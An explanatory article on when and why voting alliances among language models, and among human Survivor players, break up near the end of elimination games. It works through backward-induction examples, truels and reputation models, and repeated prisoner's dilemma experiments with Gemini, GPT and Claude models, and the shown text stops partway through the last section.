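# How voting blocs of language models break up at the end of elimination games

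## How an elimination game works and what holds a voting bloc together

In an elimination game, the players vote out one player each round until a fixed number remain. Most versions stop at two, and the eliminated players then choose the winner. The best-known example is the television show *Survivor*. In recent years, researchers and independent developers have also run games in which all the players are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The models talk to each other in ordinary English, and some agree to vote together. These agreements become harder to keep late in the game, when the allies run out of other players to vote for. There is little data on how and when the agreements break down, and most of it comes from single games and self-published benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models).

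### One game from start to finish

Suppose eight players begin. Every round has the same steps:

1. Each player makes a short public statement, which all the others can read.
2. Players pair off and exchange private messages.
3. Each player secretly names one other player to remove.
4. The player with the most votes leaves. This need not be a majority: three votes out of eight are enough if nobody else has more than two. Chance or a second ballot settles a tie, depending on the version.

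Games differ in whether players talk privately or publicly first. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) puts private conversations before the public pitches, while *Elimination Game Benchmark* (lechmazur) opens each round with public statements.

After six rounds, two finalists remain, and the six eliminated players form the jury. Each finalist argues for their own victory, the jurors vote, and the finalist with more votes wins.

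When the players are language models, a program acts as host. It sends each model only the rules and the messages that player is allowed to see, and it treats the model's reply as a statement or a vote. A "private" conversation is text that the host sends to two players and withholds from the rest.

### What a bloc buys its members

A voting bloc is two or more players who agree to spare each other and aim their votes at the same target. A remaining player who does not belong to the bloc is an outsider. (Fans of the television show sometimes mean something looser. Inside Survivor's *History of Voting Blocs* uses the term for groupings that a player joins for one vote and leaves at the next, without any lasting loyalty.)

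A voting bloc gives its members two benefits, the first of which is safety. With eight players left, a player without allies could face seven hostile votes, while a member of a bloc of three could face at most five if the other two keep their word.

The other is control over who leaves. When $n$ players are left, a bloc of $k$ members votes together for one outsider. The outsiders have $n-k$ votes and can at most put them all on one member. So the bloc is certain to eliminate its target when $k > n-k$, meaning it holds more than half the votes. A smaller bloc depends on the outsiders failing to coordinate, and succeeds as long as no other player receives $k$ or more votes.

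As long as the bloc holds, its share of the votes grows, because $n$ falls by one each round and $k$ stays the same. In a game of eight with a bloc of three, the outsiders could outvote the bloc while eight or seven players are left, if they all agreed on a name. With six left, they could force a tie. With five left, the bloc has three votes against two, and the outsiders can't stop it. It can then remove both of them, after which the three members can only vote against each other.

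The table gives an invented example with five players. Ana, Ben and Cal have formed a bloc, and Dee and Eli are outsiders.

| Voter | Vote with five players left | Vote with four players left |
|---|---|---|
| Ana (bloc) | Dee | Cal |
| Ben (bloc) | Dee | Cal |
| Cal (bloc) | Dee | Eli |
| Dee (outsider) | Ana | (on the jury) |
| Eli (outsider) | Ben | Ana |
| Result | Dee leaves, 3–1–1 | Cal leaves, 2–1–1 |

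In the first vote, the bloc stays together. Dee and Eli split their votes, but they would have lost 3–2 even if they had voted together. In the second vote, Cal again votes for an outsider, as agreed, but Ana and Ben vote for Cal.

Their two votes are betrayals, meaning votes against a player whom the voter had agreed to spare. A bloc collapses when its members vote against a fellow member, so this one collapses with four players left. That is in the endgame, the rounds with four or fewer players. The definition depends on how members vote, not on who leaves. If only Ana had voted against Cal, while Ben and Cal voted against Eli, Eli would have been eliminated 2–1–1 and Cal would have stayed in the game, but Ana would still have betrayed Cal.

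Ana and Ben may also have had a final-two pact that Cal did not know about. In a final-two pact, two players promise to take each other to the final. The pact can go unnoticed inside a larger bloc for many rounds, because both agreements require the same votes until few outsiders remain. A player can also make the same promise to several others, though at most one of those promises can be kept.

### Why no promise binds

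The rules do not enforce promises. If a player says "I will vote for Dee" and then votes for Ben, the host counts the vote for Ben and imposes no penalty. Because the ballot is secret, allies cannot look up who voted for whom.

That leaves self-interest to hold the bloc together. While there are plenty of outsiders, a member who defects loses a share in a block of votes and angers a former ally, so staying usually looks better. The choice becomes closer once the bloc has only a bare majority, because a single defector can then give the other side the majority. In the example, if Ana had joined Dee and Eli when five players were left, the three could have removed Ben or Cal by 3–2, so Dee and Eli had good reason to make her an offer.

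Secret voting also protects a traitor less as players are eliminated. Suppose the host announces the tally. With eight players left, two votes against Cal could have come from almost anyone. But if Cal is eliminated with two votes when only one outsider remains, Cal can work out that at least one came from an ally.

### Two kinds of ending

What a betrayal costs depends on how the game ends, and games with the same voting rounds can end in quite different ways.

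In a jury game, the eliminated players choose the winner from the two finalists. To win, a player must reach the final and then be preferred by a jury that includes people the player and their allies voted out. Murphy points out that aggressive play may help a player survive in the short run while alienating the people who will pick the winner. The jury penalty is the drop in a finalist's chance of winning caused by having betrayed an ally. Whether language models on a jury impose this penalty has to be tested. A jury also changes which opponent a player wants to face in the final, because a well-liked ally is a good partner for most of the game but a strong rival for the jury's votes.

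In a last-player-standing game there is no jury, and the last player left wins. Voting alone cannot decide the winner, because the final two players would vote against each other and tie. The game needs some further contest, as in So Long Sucker, a bargaining game played with coloured chips. An eliminated ally can complain but cannot vote against the player who betrayed them. Evidence about betrayal therefore does not carry over directly between these games and games with a jury.

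### The television original

The jury format comes from television. Charlie Parsons, a British producer, devised it in the 1990s, Swedish television first broadcast it in 1997 as *Expedition Robinson*, and the American network CBS launched *Survivor* in May 2000. The first American season already had the whole life of a bloc in it. When ten contestants were left, four of them voted together and the other six had no common plan. The four put their votes on one contestant, the other six votes went to six different people, and the target left by 4–1–1–1–1–1–1. The four outlasted all the outsiders. Their next vote, with nobody else left to remove, was a 2–2 tie, and on the second ballot Kelly Wiglesworth switched sides and sent her ally Susan Hawk to the jury. Hawk then voted for Wiglesworth's opponent, Richard Hatch, who won 4–3, so that Hawk's vote alone would have reversed the result. (The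 show also has contests that make the winner immune from a vote. Wiglesworth had needed them, since her allies had been planning to remove her.)

### An early version with GPT-4

Thudium, Cimini and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania built an early version of the game for language models, described in *Outwit, Outplay, Out-Generate*. They used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The paper is undated, but the newest works it cites are from April 2024. GPT-4 is several generations behind the models of 2026, so the paper is now part of the subject's history.

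Eight characters played, all running on the same model, GPT-4. Software around the model gave each character a persona and a memory of past events. The researchers tested two additions to this software. One had the character write down goals at the start of each round, and the other had it write down its impressions of what other players were thinking. Two characters had both additions, two had neither, and four had just one. The characters moved around a text map with a camp, a beach and a jungle path, and took five actions before each vote. They could talk only one to one, but any other character in the same place overheard them. Ties were broken at random. The first six players to leave chose between the last two, which made it a jury game, although Thudium and colleagues call it a "last-agent-standing" contest.

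They ran 23 games with this cast. The additions made no measurable difference to how long an agent lasted. Personality seemed to matter more. In 17 further games, three "charismatic" characters faced three "aloof" ones, and a charismatic character won 82% of the time. In another 21 games, two charismatic characters faced four aloof ones and won seven, the number expected by chance. In the 23 main games, 72.6% of agents' actions were talking, so they had many chances to form alliances, but the researchers did not count how many they formed or broke. The only evidence about blocs in these games comes from the two that the paper describes.

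In one game, a player called Akua had a strong alliance with Eliana from the opening round. Late in the game, Akua made a secret agreement with another player, Alexandra, and voted Eliana out, saying she would be too hard to beat in the final. Eliana had begun to suspect the two of them, but she tried to turn the vote on Alexandra too late. Akua and Alexandra reached the final, and Alexandra won the jury easily. Thudium and colleagues attribute her win to having discussed strategy and shared information widely, while Akua had concentrated on one ally and on searching for a hidden idol. The jury may instead have been punishing Akua for the betrayal, and one game cannot separate the two explanations.

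The other is a transcript of a round with three players left, Akua, Jamal and Marisol. Akua and Jamal had been working together for some time. Marisol, who had just voted against a former conversation partner, joined them and made an alliance with each. Marisol and Jamal then agreed to vote to eliminate Akua, but they voted for each other instead. Akua also voted for Marisol, who was eliminated 2–1.

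Thudium and colleagues describe this as Akua and Jamal choosing to stay loyal to each other. The reasons that the agents recorded with their votes fit that description badly. Jamal's was that Marisol and Akua had become too close and that removing Marisol would break them up. Akua's was that Marisol might be a threat in the final. Neither mentions any loyalty between Akua and Jamal. On the definition above, all three votes were betrayals, since each went against a player with whom the voter had just agreed to work towards the final. By that stage some betrayal was unavoidable, because everyone was allied with everyone. (The recorded reasons are themselves text that the model wrote, and may not be what produced the votes.)

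Part of the trouble was that GPT-4 was too agreeable. Thudium and colleagues found that agents told to disagree often did so in their first line, then drifted into compromise, and became more likely to accept an alliance as the conversation went on. The agreement went into their memories, and they kept changing their minds about who their allies were. An alliance in these transcripts may therefore be little more than a polite conversation, in which case its end is weak evidence about what happens to blocs that did coordinate their votes.

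The agents also seem to have drawn on the television show. The instructions never named it but used words such as "tribe" and "immunity idol", and some characters repeated the show's slogan or referred to challenges that did not exist in the game. GPT-4's training data very likely included a great deal of fan discussion. When Akua dropped a strong ally before the final, the model may have reasoned that this was a good idea or copied a familiar move from the show. Each game cost about $350 and took up to three and a half hours, so running enough of them to investigate would have been expensive and slow.

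## Why a bloc must break: reasoning back from the final two

A bloc of three or more that outlasts every outsider must vote out some of its own members, however loyal they are. Elimination voting continues until two players remain, so if the bloc has $m$ members when the last outsider leaves, $m-2$ of them will be voted out by their allies. A bloc of two avoids this because elimination voting ends when only those two are left, and the jury then chooses the winner.

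This counting argument requires only that everyone must vote, nobody can vote for themselves, and the game continues until two players remain. It doesn't require anyone to be selfish, and it doesn't prove that there will be a betrayal. Three allies might agree to stay together until they are the last three and then compete, in which case the bloc would break up as planned, without anyone breaking a promise.

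The argument also gives only the latest vote at which a bloc must break. In a game of eight, a bloc of three can stay whole until the sixth and last vote, while a bloc of five has to break by the fourth. Most of the interesting cases come earlier, because a member who foresees the break may not want to wait for it.

### When it pays to leave early

Suppose four players are left, the allies Ana, Ben and Cal and one outsider, Dee. The allies plan to vote Dee out, but Cal suspects that Ana and Ben have a final-two pact. If Cal is right and stays loyal, Dee leaves 3–1, and Ana and Ben then vote Cal out 2–1.

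Cal can join Dee instead, and both can vote for Ana. Ana and Ben still vote for Dee, so the vote is tied 2–2, and the game's tie-break rule decides who leaves. If the host tosses a coin, half the time Ana leaves, and Cal and Dee can outvote Ben in the next round. The other half of the time Dee leaves, and Cal faces Ana and Ben, former allies who now have a good reason to vote for Cal.

Let $d$ be the chance that Ana and Ben would drop a loyal Cal from the last three. Let $t$ be the chance that the tie-break removes Ana, and $k$ the chance that Cal reaches the final once Ana has gone. Loyalty gets Cal to the final with probability $1-d$. Defection does so with probability $tk$, assuming that Ana and Ben always punish a failed attempt. So defecting is the better route to the final when

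$$tk > 1-d.$$

If the coin is fair and Dee is reliable, $tk$ is 0.5, so Cal should defect if the chance of being dropped is above one half. A member with no idea who will be dropped would put that chance at one third and should stay. Ana and Ben therefore have a strong reason to hide their pact from Cal until Dee has gone.

Other tie rules change the answer. *Survivor* has at times sent home whichever tied player had received more votes in earlier rounds. That would usually be the outsider, so $t$ would be close to zero and Cal would gain nothing by defecting. Some evidence from television suggests that votes are harder to predict when the tie-break is uncertain. Yuan studied *The Weakest Link*, a quiz show whose contestants vote each other out until two are left to compete for the money. The last three contestants' votes fit game theory's predictions well when only one tie-breaker was possible,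 but much less well when the tie-breaker was uncertain.

Cal would have done better to leave a round earlier, when joining two outsiders would have made a 3–2 majority without a tie-break. In general, if one member leaves a bloc of $m$ and all the outsiders cooperate, the bloc has $m-1$ votes and the other side has $n-m+1$, where $n$ is the number of players left. The table gives the result for three bloc sizes.

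| Members in the bloc | One defector can win the vote outright | One defector can force a tie | No outsiders remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 or more players left | 4 left | 3 left |
| 4 | 7 or more left | 6 left | 4 left |
| 5 | 9 or more left | 8 left | 5 left |

A member who expects to be the first to go from a bloc of four therefore has to act with six or seven players left. With five left, the other three allies outvote the defector and the last outsider 3–2. So larger blocs have their dangerous moment well before the endgame, even though the counting argument would let them survive until later. (Two members who both expect to be dropped can still leave together.)

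### Three players with unequal chances

The analysis so far has assumed that players care only about reaching the final. They also care whom they meet there, and this decides which pacts are likely to break. We can work out which ones by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and then stepping back one round at a time, assuming that whoever makes each later choice will choose what is best for them.

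Here is an invented example. Give each player a jury strength, a number for how well the player does with the jury: Ana has 4, Ben has 3 and Cal has 2. A finalist's chance of winning is their own strength divided by the sum of the two,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j}.$$

Ana would beat Ben with probability 4/7 (0.571) and Cal with probability 4/6 (0.667). Ben would beat Cal with probability 3/5 (0.6).

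With these three left, Ben has a 0.429 chance of winning a final against Ana and 0.6 against Cal, so Ben wants Ana out. Cal has a 0.333 chance against Ana and 0.4 against Ben, so Cal also wants Ana out. Ana would rather remove Ben, but has only one vote. Ben and Cal therefore vote Ana out 2–1, even though Ana would be the favourite in a final against either of them.

A pact between Ana and either Ben or Cal breaks, because Ben and Cal each do better by switching to the other. Only the pact between Ben and Cal holds, since each would rather face the other than Ana. The same is true for any three unequal strengths, because both weaker players want to remove the strongest.

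Game theorists call this kind of problem a truel, a duel with three people, in which the best shot is often the first target. In *Solving the simultaneous truel in The Weakest Link*, Gonzalez, Castaneda and Scott (2019) treated the quiz show's three-player vote as a truel and calculated the Nash equilibria for the American, French and British versions. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own.

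Simultaneous votes can have several equilibria. Suppose Ana is voting for Ben, and Cal believes Ben will vote for Cal. Cal then does best to join Ana and remove Ben, because voting for Ana would produce a three-way tie and might send Cal home. Ben can't prevent this alone, so these votes are also an equilibrium. Yuan similarly found that reasonable assumptions could produce equilibria to fit every outcome observed on the quiz show. The pact between Ben and Cal has the advantage that they can talk before the vote and would both gain from agreeing. If they never talk, or don't believe each other, the strongest player may survive.

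### One round earlier

One vote earlier, there is also a fourth player, Dee, who has a jury strength of 1. Whoever leaves at this vote, the strongest of the remaining three will leave next, so this vote determines who reaches the final and each player's chance of winning.

| Leaves now | Leaves next | Final | Ana | Ben | Cal | Dee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Ben | Cal and Dee | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
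| Ben | Ana | Cal and Dee | 0 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| Cal | Ana | Ben and Dee | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Dee | Ana | Ben and Cal | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

With four players left, Ben needs Ana to stay, but will want Ana out when three are left. If Ana leaves now, Ben becomes the strongest of the remaining three and is the next to go. Ben should therefore protect Ana for exactly one more round. Ben's votes would look loyal to Ana with four players left and disloyal with three, although Ben's aim is the same in both rounds.

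*Sequential Elimination Voting Games* (2022) studies a simpler procedure, in which voters take turns striking out candidates in a known order. It proves that when every voter reasons backwards, the winner is the same as if they took turns in reverse order and each struck out the remaining candidate they liked least. Early voters shouldn't strike out a candidate whom a later voter will remove anyway. The theorem doesn't cover the games discussed here, where the voters are also the candidates and all vote at once. But Ben's reason for sparing Ana is much the same, since the others will help remove Ana in the next round.

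Cal and Dee both want either Ana or Ben to leave, and they don't care which. That makes them natural partners, with two votes. Ben wants Cal to leave. Ana wins nothing whatever happens, and yet Ana's vote can decide the round:

- If Cal and Dee vote for Ben, and Ana joins them, Ben leaves 3–1.
- If Cal and Dee vote for Ben, and Ana joins Ben against Cal, the result is a 2–2 tie.
- If Cal and Dee vote for Ana, Ana can still force a tie by joining Ben against Cal.

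A player in Ana's position has nothing to lose and is worth bargaining with. Ben's obvious offer is a place in the final. On the assumptions so far, Ana shouldn't believe it, because Ben will want to break the promise as soon as three players are left.

### How large a jury penalty would save a pact?

The jury could make such a promise believable. If jurors hold a betrayal against a finalist, switching to a weaker opponent carries a penalty, and the example shows how large that penalty must be to deter the switch.

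In the three-player game, suppose that Ana and Ben have promised to vote out Cal. Cal is about to lose and will offer either of them a deal. Accepting would raise Ben's chance of winning by $0.6-0.429=0.171$, because he would face Cal instead of Ana in the final. Ana would gain $0.667-0.571=0.095$ by facing Cal instead of Ben. The pact therefore survives only if the penalty for betrayal would lower Ben's chance of winning by more than 0.171 and Ana's by more than 0.095.

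A pact between Ana and Cal is more stable. Ana has no reason to break it, because Ana has a better chance against Cal in the final than against Ben. Cal would gain only 0.067 by switching to Ben. If any player who betrays an ally loses 0.1, Ana's pact with Cal holds but the one with Ben doesn't. So a strong player may be safer with a weak ally than with another strong one, and would also have an easier final.

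On a small jury, one betrayed ally's vote can lower Ben's chance of beating Cal by more than the 0.171 needed to make betrayal a bad choice. Suppose that Ana, if betrayed, is certain to vote against Ben, and that the other jurors vote independently, each as likely to favour Ben as before. With a jury of five, Ben's chance against Cal falls from 0.6 to about 0.40, which is worse than the 0.429 Ben would have had against Ana, so Ben keeps the promise to Ana. With a jury of nine, it falls only to about 0.46, so betrayal is still the better choice. One angry juror matters less on a larger jury, unless the anger spreads to the others.

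The penalty also changes the bargaining with four players left. If Cal leaves first, Ben would later gain $0.75-0.429=0.321$ by dropping Ana for Dee. If Dee leaves first, he would gain only 0.171 by dropping Ana for Cal. With a penalty of 0.2, Ana can therefore trust Ben's promise only if Dee leaves first, so she should ask Ben to help remove Dee, the weakest player. If they succeed, Ana's chance of winning rises from zero to 0.571. Ben's chance is 0.429, which is less than the 0.6 available without the promise but more than the zero he would get if Ana joined Cal and Dee.

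Players may have reasons to keep a pact other than fear of the jury. *Three principles of economics lessons as taught by a reality television show* (Karlan, 2017) uses *Survivor* to argue that pride and honour may be among the things a person is trying to maximise. A player who dislikes breaking promises would keep the same pacts as a player who fears the jury, so a pact that holds is not by itself evidence of a jury penalty.

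### Why a junta of three can last

Some groups stay together even though they face the same danger as a bloc. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin explain how in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), published in 2008 as "Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies". In their model, each member of a ruling group has some amount of power, and under majority rule, any subgroup with more than half of the group's power can expel the rest. Expelled members can't return, and promises aren't binding. Members want above all to stay in the group. Their second priority is for the group to be small, so that their own share of power is larger.

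Among three rulers with powers of 3, 4 and 5, any two can throw out the third. If the rulers with 4 and 5 throw out the ruler with 3, the ruler with 5 has more than half of the remaining power and throws out the ruler with 4. The ruler with 4 foresees this and refuses to take part. The ruler with 3 also refuses, because it would be the weaker member of any pair. All three stay, since any pair that took over would then lose its weaker member. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

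The result holds only if no ruler outweighs the other two together and no two rulers have exactly equal power. A ruler who outweighed the other two could throw them both out. Two rulers with equal power are safe from each other, since neither has more than half, so among three exact equals any two could remove the third without risking their own removal. When powers are nearly equal and a majority decides, the stable sizes are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on. A group of seven is stable because any group of four to six left after a removal would shrink again to three.

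An elimination game takes away this resting point by forcing a removal every round, so three players can't stop even if they would all prefer to. The jury also changes the game, because it protects the last two players from each other's votes. The ruler with 4 refuses to purge the ruler with 3 for fear of being next. With three players left in a jury game, Ben has no such fear, because no elimination vote follows Ana's removal. With four left, another elimination vote does follow, so Ben spares Ana for the same reason as the ruler with 4.

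### Doubts about reasoning backwards

The counting argument follows from the rules, so it holds even if the players are confused. The predictions about who turns on whom are less reliable, because they assume that every player works out the later rounds correctly and expects everyone else to do the same.

Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, doubted that real players ever treat each other as so dependable. He described a player who can either take a sure sum or let a stranger decide whether both get nothing or the player gets a million dollars and the stranger gets one dollar. A sensible stranger would take the dollar, but most people Rosenthal asked would accept a sure sum of less than a million rather than depend on the stranger to do so.

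The same paper contains what later writers called the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass, and passing gives both the prospect of more money later. The last mover does slightly better by ending it. The player before should expect that and end it first, and so on back to the opening move, so in every Nash equilibrium the first player ends the game at once. Rosenthal then supposed that players are less reliable when less is at stake for them, and gave a formula for the chance that they make the better choice. In his example, the last mover passes by mistake 10% of the time. The player before therefore loses less by passing, and does so 22% of the time. The chance of passing rises with each step back and reaches 100% before the reasoning gets to the first move.

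Suppose players make such mistakes in the example with Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee. With three players left, each of the two weaker players fails to vote for the strongest 10% of the time, and three-way ties are settled at random. Ana then wins about 10% of the games that reach a final three of Ana, Ben and Cal, compared with none under perfect reasoning. Ben's chance of winning is about 0.64 if Cal leaves first, 0.52 if Dee does and 0.12 if Ana does. Ben's order of preference is therefore unchanged, and Ben still needs a shield. But Ana is no longer indifferent, and does very slightly better if Ben leaves first (0.124) than if Cal does (0.121). Whether Ana helps Ben depends on this difference, which is so small that it could go the other way.

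A different objection concerns players who move more than once. *King of the Hill* (Dufwenberg and Van Essen, 2016) traces it to Kaushik Basu and Phil Reny in the mid-1980s. If a player has already done something that backward induction rules out, it is awkward to assume that the same player will follow it from then on. This applies to elimination games, where survivors vote every round. An ally who stayed loyal when a selfish player would have defected has given some evidence that it will be loyal again.

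Dufwenberg and Van Essen built a game to which the objection does not apply, and ran it with students at the University of Alabama. In one version, players stood in a line and each in turn could seize a hill or end the game. Holding the hill at the end paid $8, never having seized it paid $4, and losing it to a later player paid nothing. The last player should always seize the hill, so the one before should not, so the one before that should, and so on. In the other version, everyone still eligible chose at the same time. With two players, 79–87% of the students gave the full solution, compared with 4–24% with three players and 0–19% with four. Practice on the two-player game raised the three-player figure to 42–59% and the four-player figure to 17–43%. The groups were small, with around 20 students each in the longer games, but the drop from two players to three is too large to be due to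 chance.

The comparison with elimination games is loose, but it suggests when people might fail to look far enough ahead. With three players left, a voter only has to compare two finals. With four, the voter also has to predict the three-player vote, and with five, the next two votes. If people can predict one vote ahead but mostly fail at two, the calculations above are plausible for the last two votes and doubtful before that. There is separate evidence, from repeated games, on whether language models look further ahead.

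Larger prizes don't seem to solve the problem. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022), in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, examined more than 40 years of *The Price Is Right*, where contestants take turns in a game that backward induction can solve, and they list limited foresight among the paper's themes. By contrast, Moore and Stearns (2000), in *Law and Economics of Survivor*, compared the first American season with three simple games of rational choice and judged that the theory did well. But that was only one season, and a simple model can fit one season without being much use for predicting the next.

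### Could a reputation for loyalty hold a bloc together?

Players may also have a selfish reason to act loyal. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) studied two players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. When both know how many rounds there will be, backward induction leads to defection in every round. Both defect in the last round because their choices there can't affect any later round. Since they will defect in the last round regardless, they also have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

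Kreps and colleagues changed one assumption by letting one player believe, with some small probability $\delta$, that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the partner's previous move. A rational partner now has a reason to imitate tit-for-tat, since its first unprovoked defection would reveal that it can play other strategies. They proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on $\delta$ and the payoffs, but not on the length of the game, so the players cooperate in most rounds of a long enough game. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model in an experiment and reported that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

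A bloc member might reason similarly and stay loyal in order to look like someone who always is. But elimination games are short. Let mutual cooperation pay 1, defecting on a cooperator pay 1.5, and cooperating with a defector cost 1. Leaving aside equilibria that another one improves on, the proof then guarantees cooperation only while more than

$$1+\frac{7+2\delta}{\delta}$$

rounds remain. With $\delta$ at one in ten, that is 73 rounds. A game of eight players has six votes. Kreps and colleagues point out that the limit is far from tight: with $\delta$ equal to 1 it gives ten rounds, when the players should in fact defect only in the last. So cooperation is possible in a much shorter game, but this theorem doesn't promise it.

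Reputations are also harder to build in elimination games. In the model, each player sees what the other did and can retaliate in the next round, but in these games the ballot is secret and a successful vote sends the victim to the jury. Players also have less to gain from cooperating. Only one can win, so the remaining players' chances of winning add up to one. Loyalty helps allies by raising their chances at the outsiders' expense, so once the outsiders are gone, any gain for one ally is a loss for another.

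Cooperation would be easier if players didn't know when the game would end. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to allow cooperation. But players of an elimination game can count how many of them are left, so they normally know how many votes remain.

### When nobody is sure whom the jury likes

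In all the examples, everyone knows the jury strengths. In a real game, players have to guess them from how the others talk and from who is already on the jury. This makes Rosenthal's doubt more serious, because uncertainty shrinks the expected gain from a betrayal. Suppose Ben thinks there is a 60% chance that Ana has strength 4 and Cal has 2, and a 40% chance of the reverse. Removing Ana instead of Cal then raises Ben's chance of winning by 0.171 if Ana is the stronger player and lowers it by the same amount if Cal is, so the expected gain is about 0.034. A jury penalty of 0.04 would be enough to keep Ben loyal, compared with 0.171 when he knew the strengths.

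Players may also disagree about the ranking. If Ana thinks Ben is the stronger opponent, Ben thinks Cal is, and Cal thinks Ana is, the vote with three players left is a 1–1–1 tie. With four players left, each has to guess what the others believe about the jury as well as what the jury believes. The shield argument depends on Ben knowing that the others consider Ana the greater threat. If they see Ben as the greater threat, protecting Ana is a mistake.

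The objection about repeated moves becomes weaker. A surprising vote no longer shows that a player is bad at reasoning backwards, because the player may have reasoned well from a different guess about the jury.

Uncertainty about jury strengths alone doesn't support the argument from reputation, since not knowing who is popular gives nobody a reason to pretend to be loyal. Uncertainty about the jury penalty comes closer to supporting it, because an ally who expects a large penalty prefers to stay loyal to a loyal partner, and other players may not know whether their ally is of this kind. Kreps and colleagues studied a version of this in their repeated game and found that defection in every round was still the only equilibrium when only one player had such doubts about the other. When both had them, the players could cooperate until near the end or not at all, depending on what each expected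 of the other.

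## Do language models look ahead to the last round? Evidence from repeated games

The predictions about when allies turn on each other assume that players think about later rounds. Researchers have tested whether language models do this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a simpler game with two players and no votes. The experimenter can tell the players exactly how many rounds remain, or how likely another round is.

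### What the theory predicts

In the usual version of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate in a round get 3 points each, and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. When both know which round is the last, backward induction predicts that both players will defect in every round.

With a random ending, there is no known last round to reason back from. What matters is the chance of another round, $q$. Suppose the partner plays tit-for-tat and both have cooperated so far. Defecting once earns 5 points instead of 3. If there is another round, the partner retaliates, and a player who goes back to cooperating gets 0 instead of 3. A single defection therefore pays when

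$$2 > 3q,$$

which means when the chance of another round is below two thirds. (Defecting in every remaining round beats steady cooperation only when $q$ is below one half.)

### Tournaments that could end at any time

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran seven tournaments in which a match could end after any round. The chance of ending was 10%, 25% or 75%, so matches lasted about 10, 4 or 1.3 rounds on average.

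Six of the tournaments had 24 players, starting with two copies each of a Google model, an OpenAI model and ten simple programs such as tit-for-tat. Everyone played everyone else. High scorers got more copies in the next phase, and low scorers could die out. The seventh tournament put models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic against a program that estimates its opponent's strategy and another that moves at random. Before each move, the model received the payoffs, the history of the match and the chance of its ending, and was told to give a short explanation followed by a choice.

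The table gives the share of moves on which each company's model cooperated.

| Tournament | Chance of ending after each round | Gemini (Google) | GPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 10% | 63.1% | 80.9% | – |
| Older models | 25% | 47.3% | 80.2% | – |
| Newer models | 10% | 85.2% | 87.6% | – |
| Newer models | 25% | 76.8% | 87.1% | – |
| Newer models | 75% | 2.2% | 95.7% | – |
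| Newer models, with a random player put back in each phase | 10% | 84.4% | 87.3% | – |
| Three companies' models together | 10% | 92.5% | 95.7% | 95.8% |

The newer Gemini model changed its play most when the game had a 75% chance of ending after each round, as the theory predicts. At 10% and 25%, the chance of another round is above two thirds, so cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner is the better choice. At 75%, it is far below two thirds, and Gemini almost stopped cooperating. It ended that tournament with 16 of the 24 places. OpenAI's model cooperated more than before and died out. Claude played only at 10%, so we can't tell how it would respond if games were likely to end sooner.

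Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament once, and the opponents changed as some players multiplied and others disappeared. Different opponents may therefore explain part of the smaller drop in Gemini's cooperation, from 85% to 77%, but the drop to 2% is too large for that explanation to be convincing. The models were also small and are now several generations old. The "newer" pair were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, and the Claude model was Claude 3 Haiku.

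### Did OpenAI's model stop thinking about the end?

The chance of a match ending stayed the same from the first move to the last, but differed between tournaments. 404 Media's *Gemini Is 'Strict and Punitive' While ChatGPT Is 'Catastrophically' Cooperative, Researchers Say* described Gemini as turning to defection as the final round approached, and OpenAI's models as less influenced by the length of the game as the end became more likely. The comparison behind both descriptions is between tournaments, not between earlier and later rounds of a match.

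The claim about attention comes from the models' written explanations. Two other language models read a tenth of them and marked whether each mentioned how long the match might last. The overall figures were 94% for Gemini and 76% for OpenAI's models. The breakdown by tournament gives lower numbers:

| Chance of ending | Gemini explanations mentioning the horizon | OpenAI explanations mentioning the horizon |
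|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.6% (696 of 1,077) | 58.3% (380 of 652) |
| 25% | 55.0% (120 of 218) | 42.6% (55 of 129) |
| 75% | 98.6% (146 of 148) | 30.0% (3 of 10) |

Even when the tournament that kept adding a random player is included, these counts combine to about 70% for Gemini and 58% for OpenAI, which doesn't match the overall figures. Both companies' models mentioned the horizon less at 25% than at 10%. They moved in opposite directions only at 75%, where OpenAI's figure is based on ten explanations. There is good evidence that OpenAI's model failed to adjust its play in this tournament, but much weaker evidence that it paid less and less attention to the end.

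It is also unclear whether the explanations caused the choices. Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that they did, because the model writes its reasons first and the move has to follow from them. In their example, Gemini wrongly calculated that a match with a 75% chance of ending would last four rounds, and then cooperated as if it would. At a 25% chance of ending, Gemini also cooperated less often when its explanation mentioned the horizon (62.5%) than when it didn't (81.6%). This could mean that thinking about the end led Gemini to defect, or that Gemini was already inclined to defect and mentioned the end to justify it.

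Other experiments support the more general finding that a shorter future reduces cooperation. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), language models could give up some of their own reward to help others and pass on gossip about who had helped. The experiment varied the weight placed on future rewards, which has the same effect on the calculation as varying the chance of another round. Most models, especially those built for extended reasoning, cooperated more when future rewards had more weight, though each setting had only five runs.

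### Games with a known last round

Repeated games of known length resemble elimination games more closely. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games. In the cooperation games, the prompt stated the current round and the total number of rounds, usually ten. The two options had neutral labels such as J and F, so that a model could not respond to the word "defect".

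The table gives cooperation rates for eight of the models, pooled across several games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and some four-player games.

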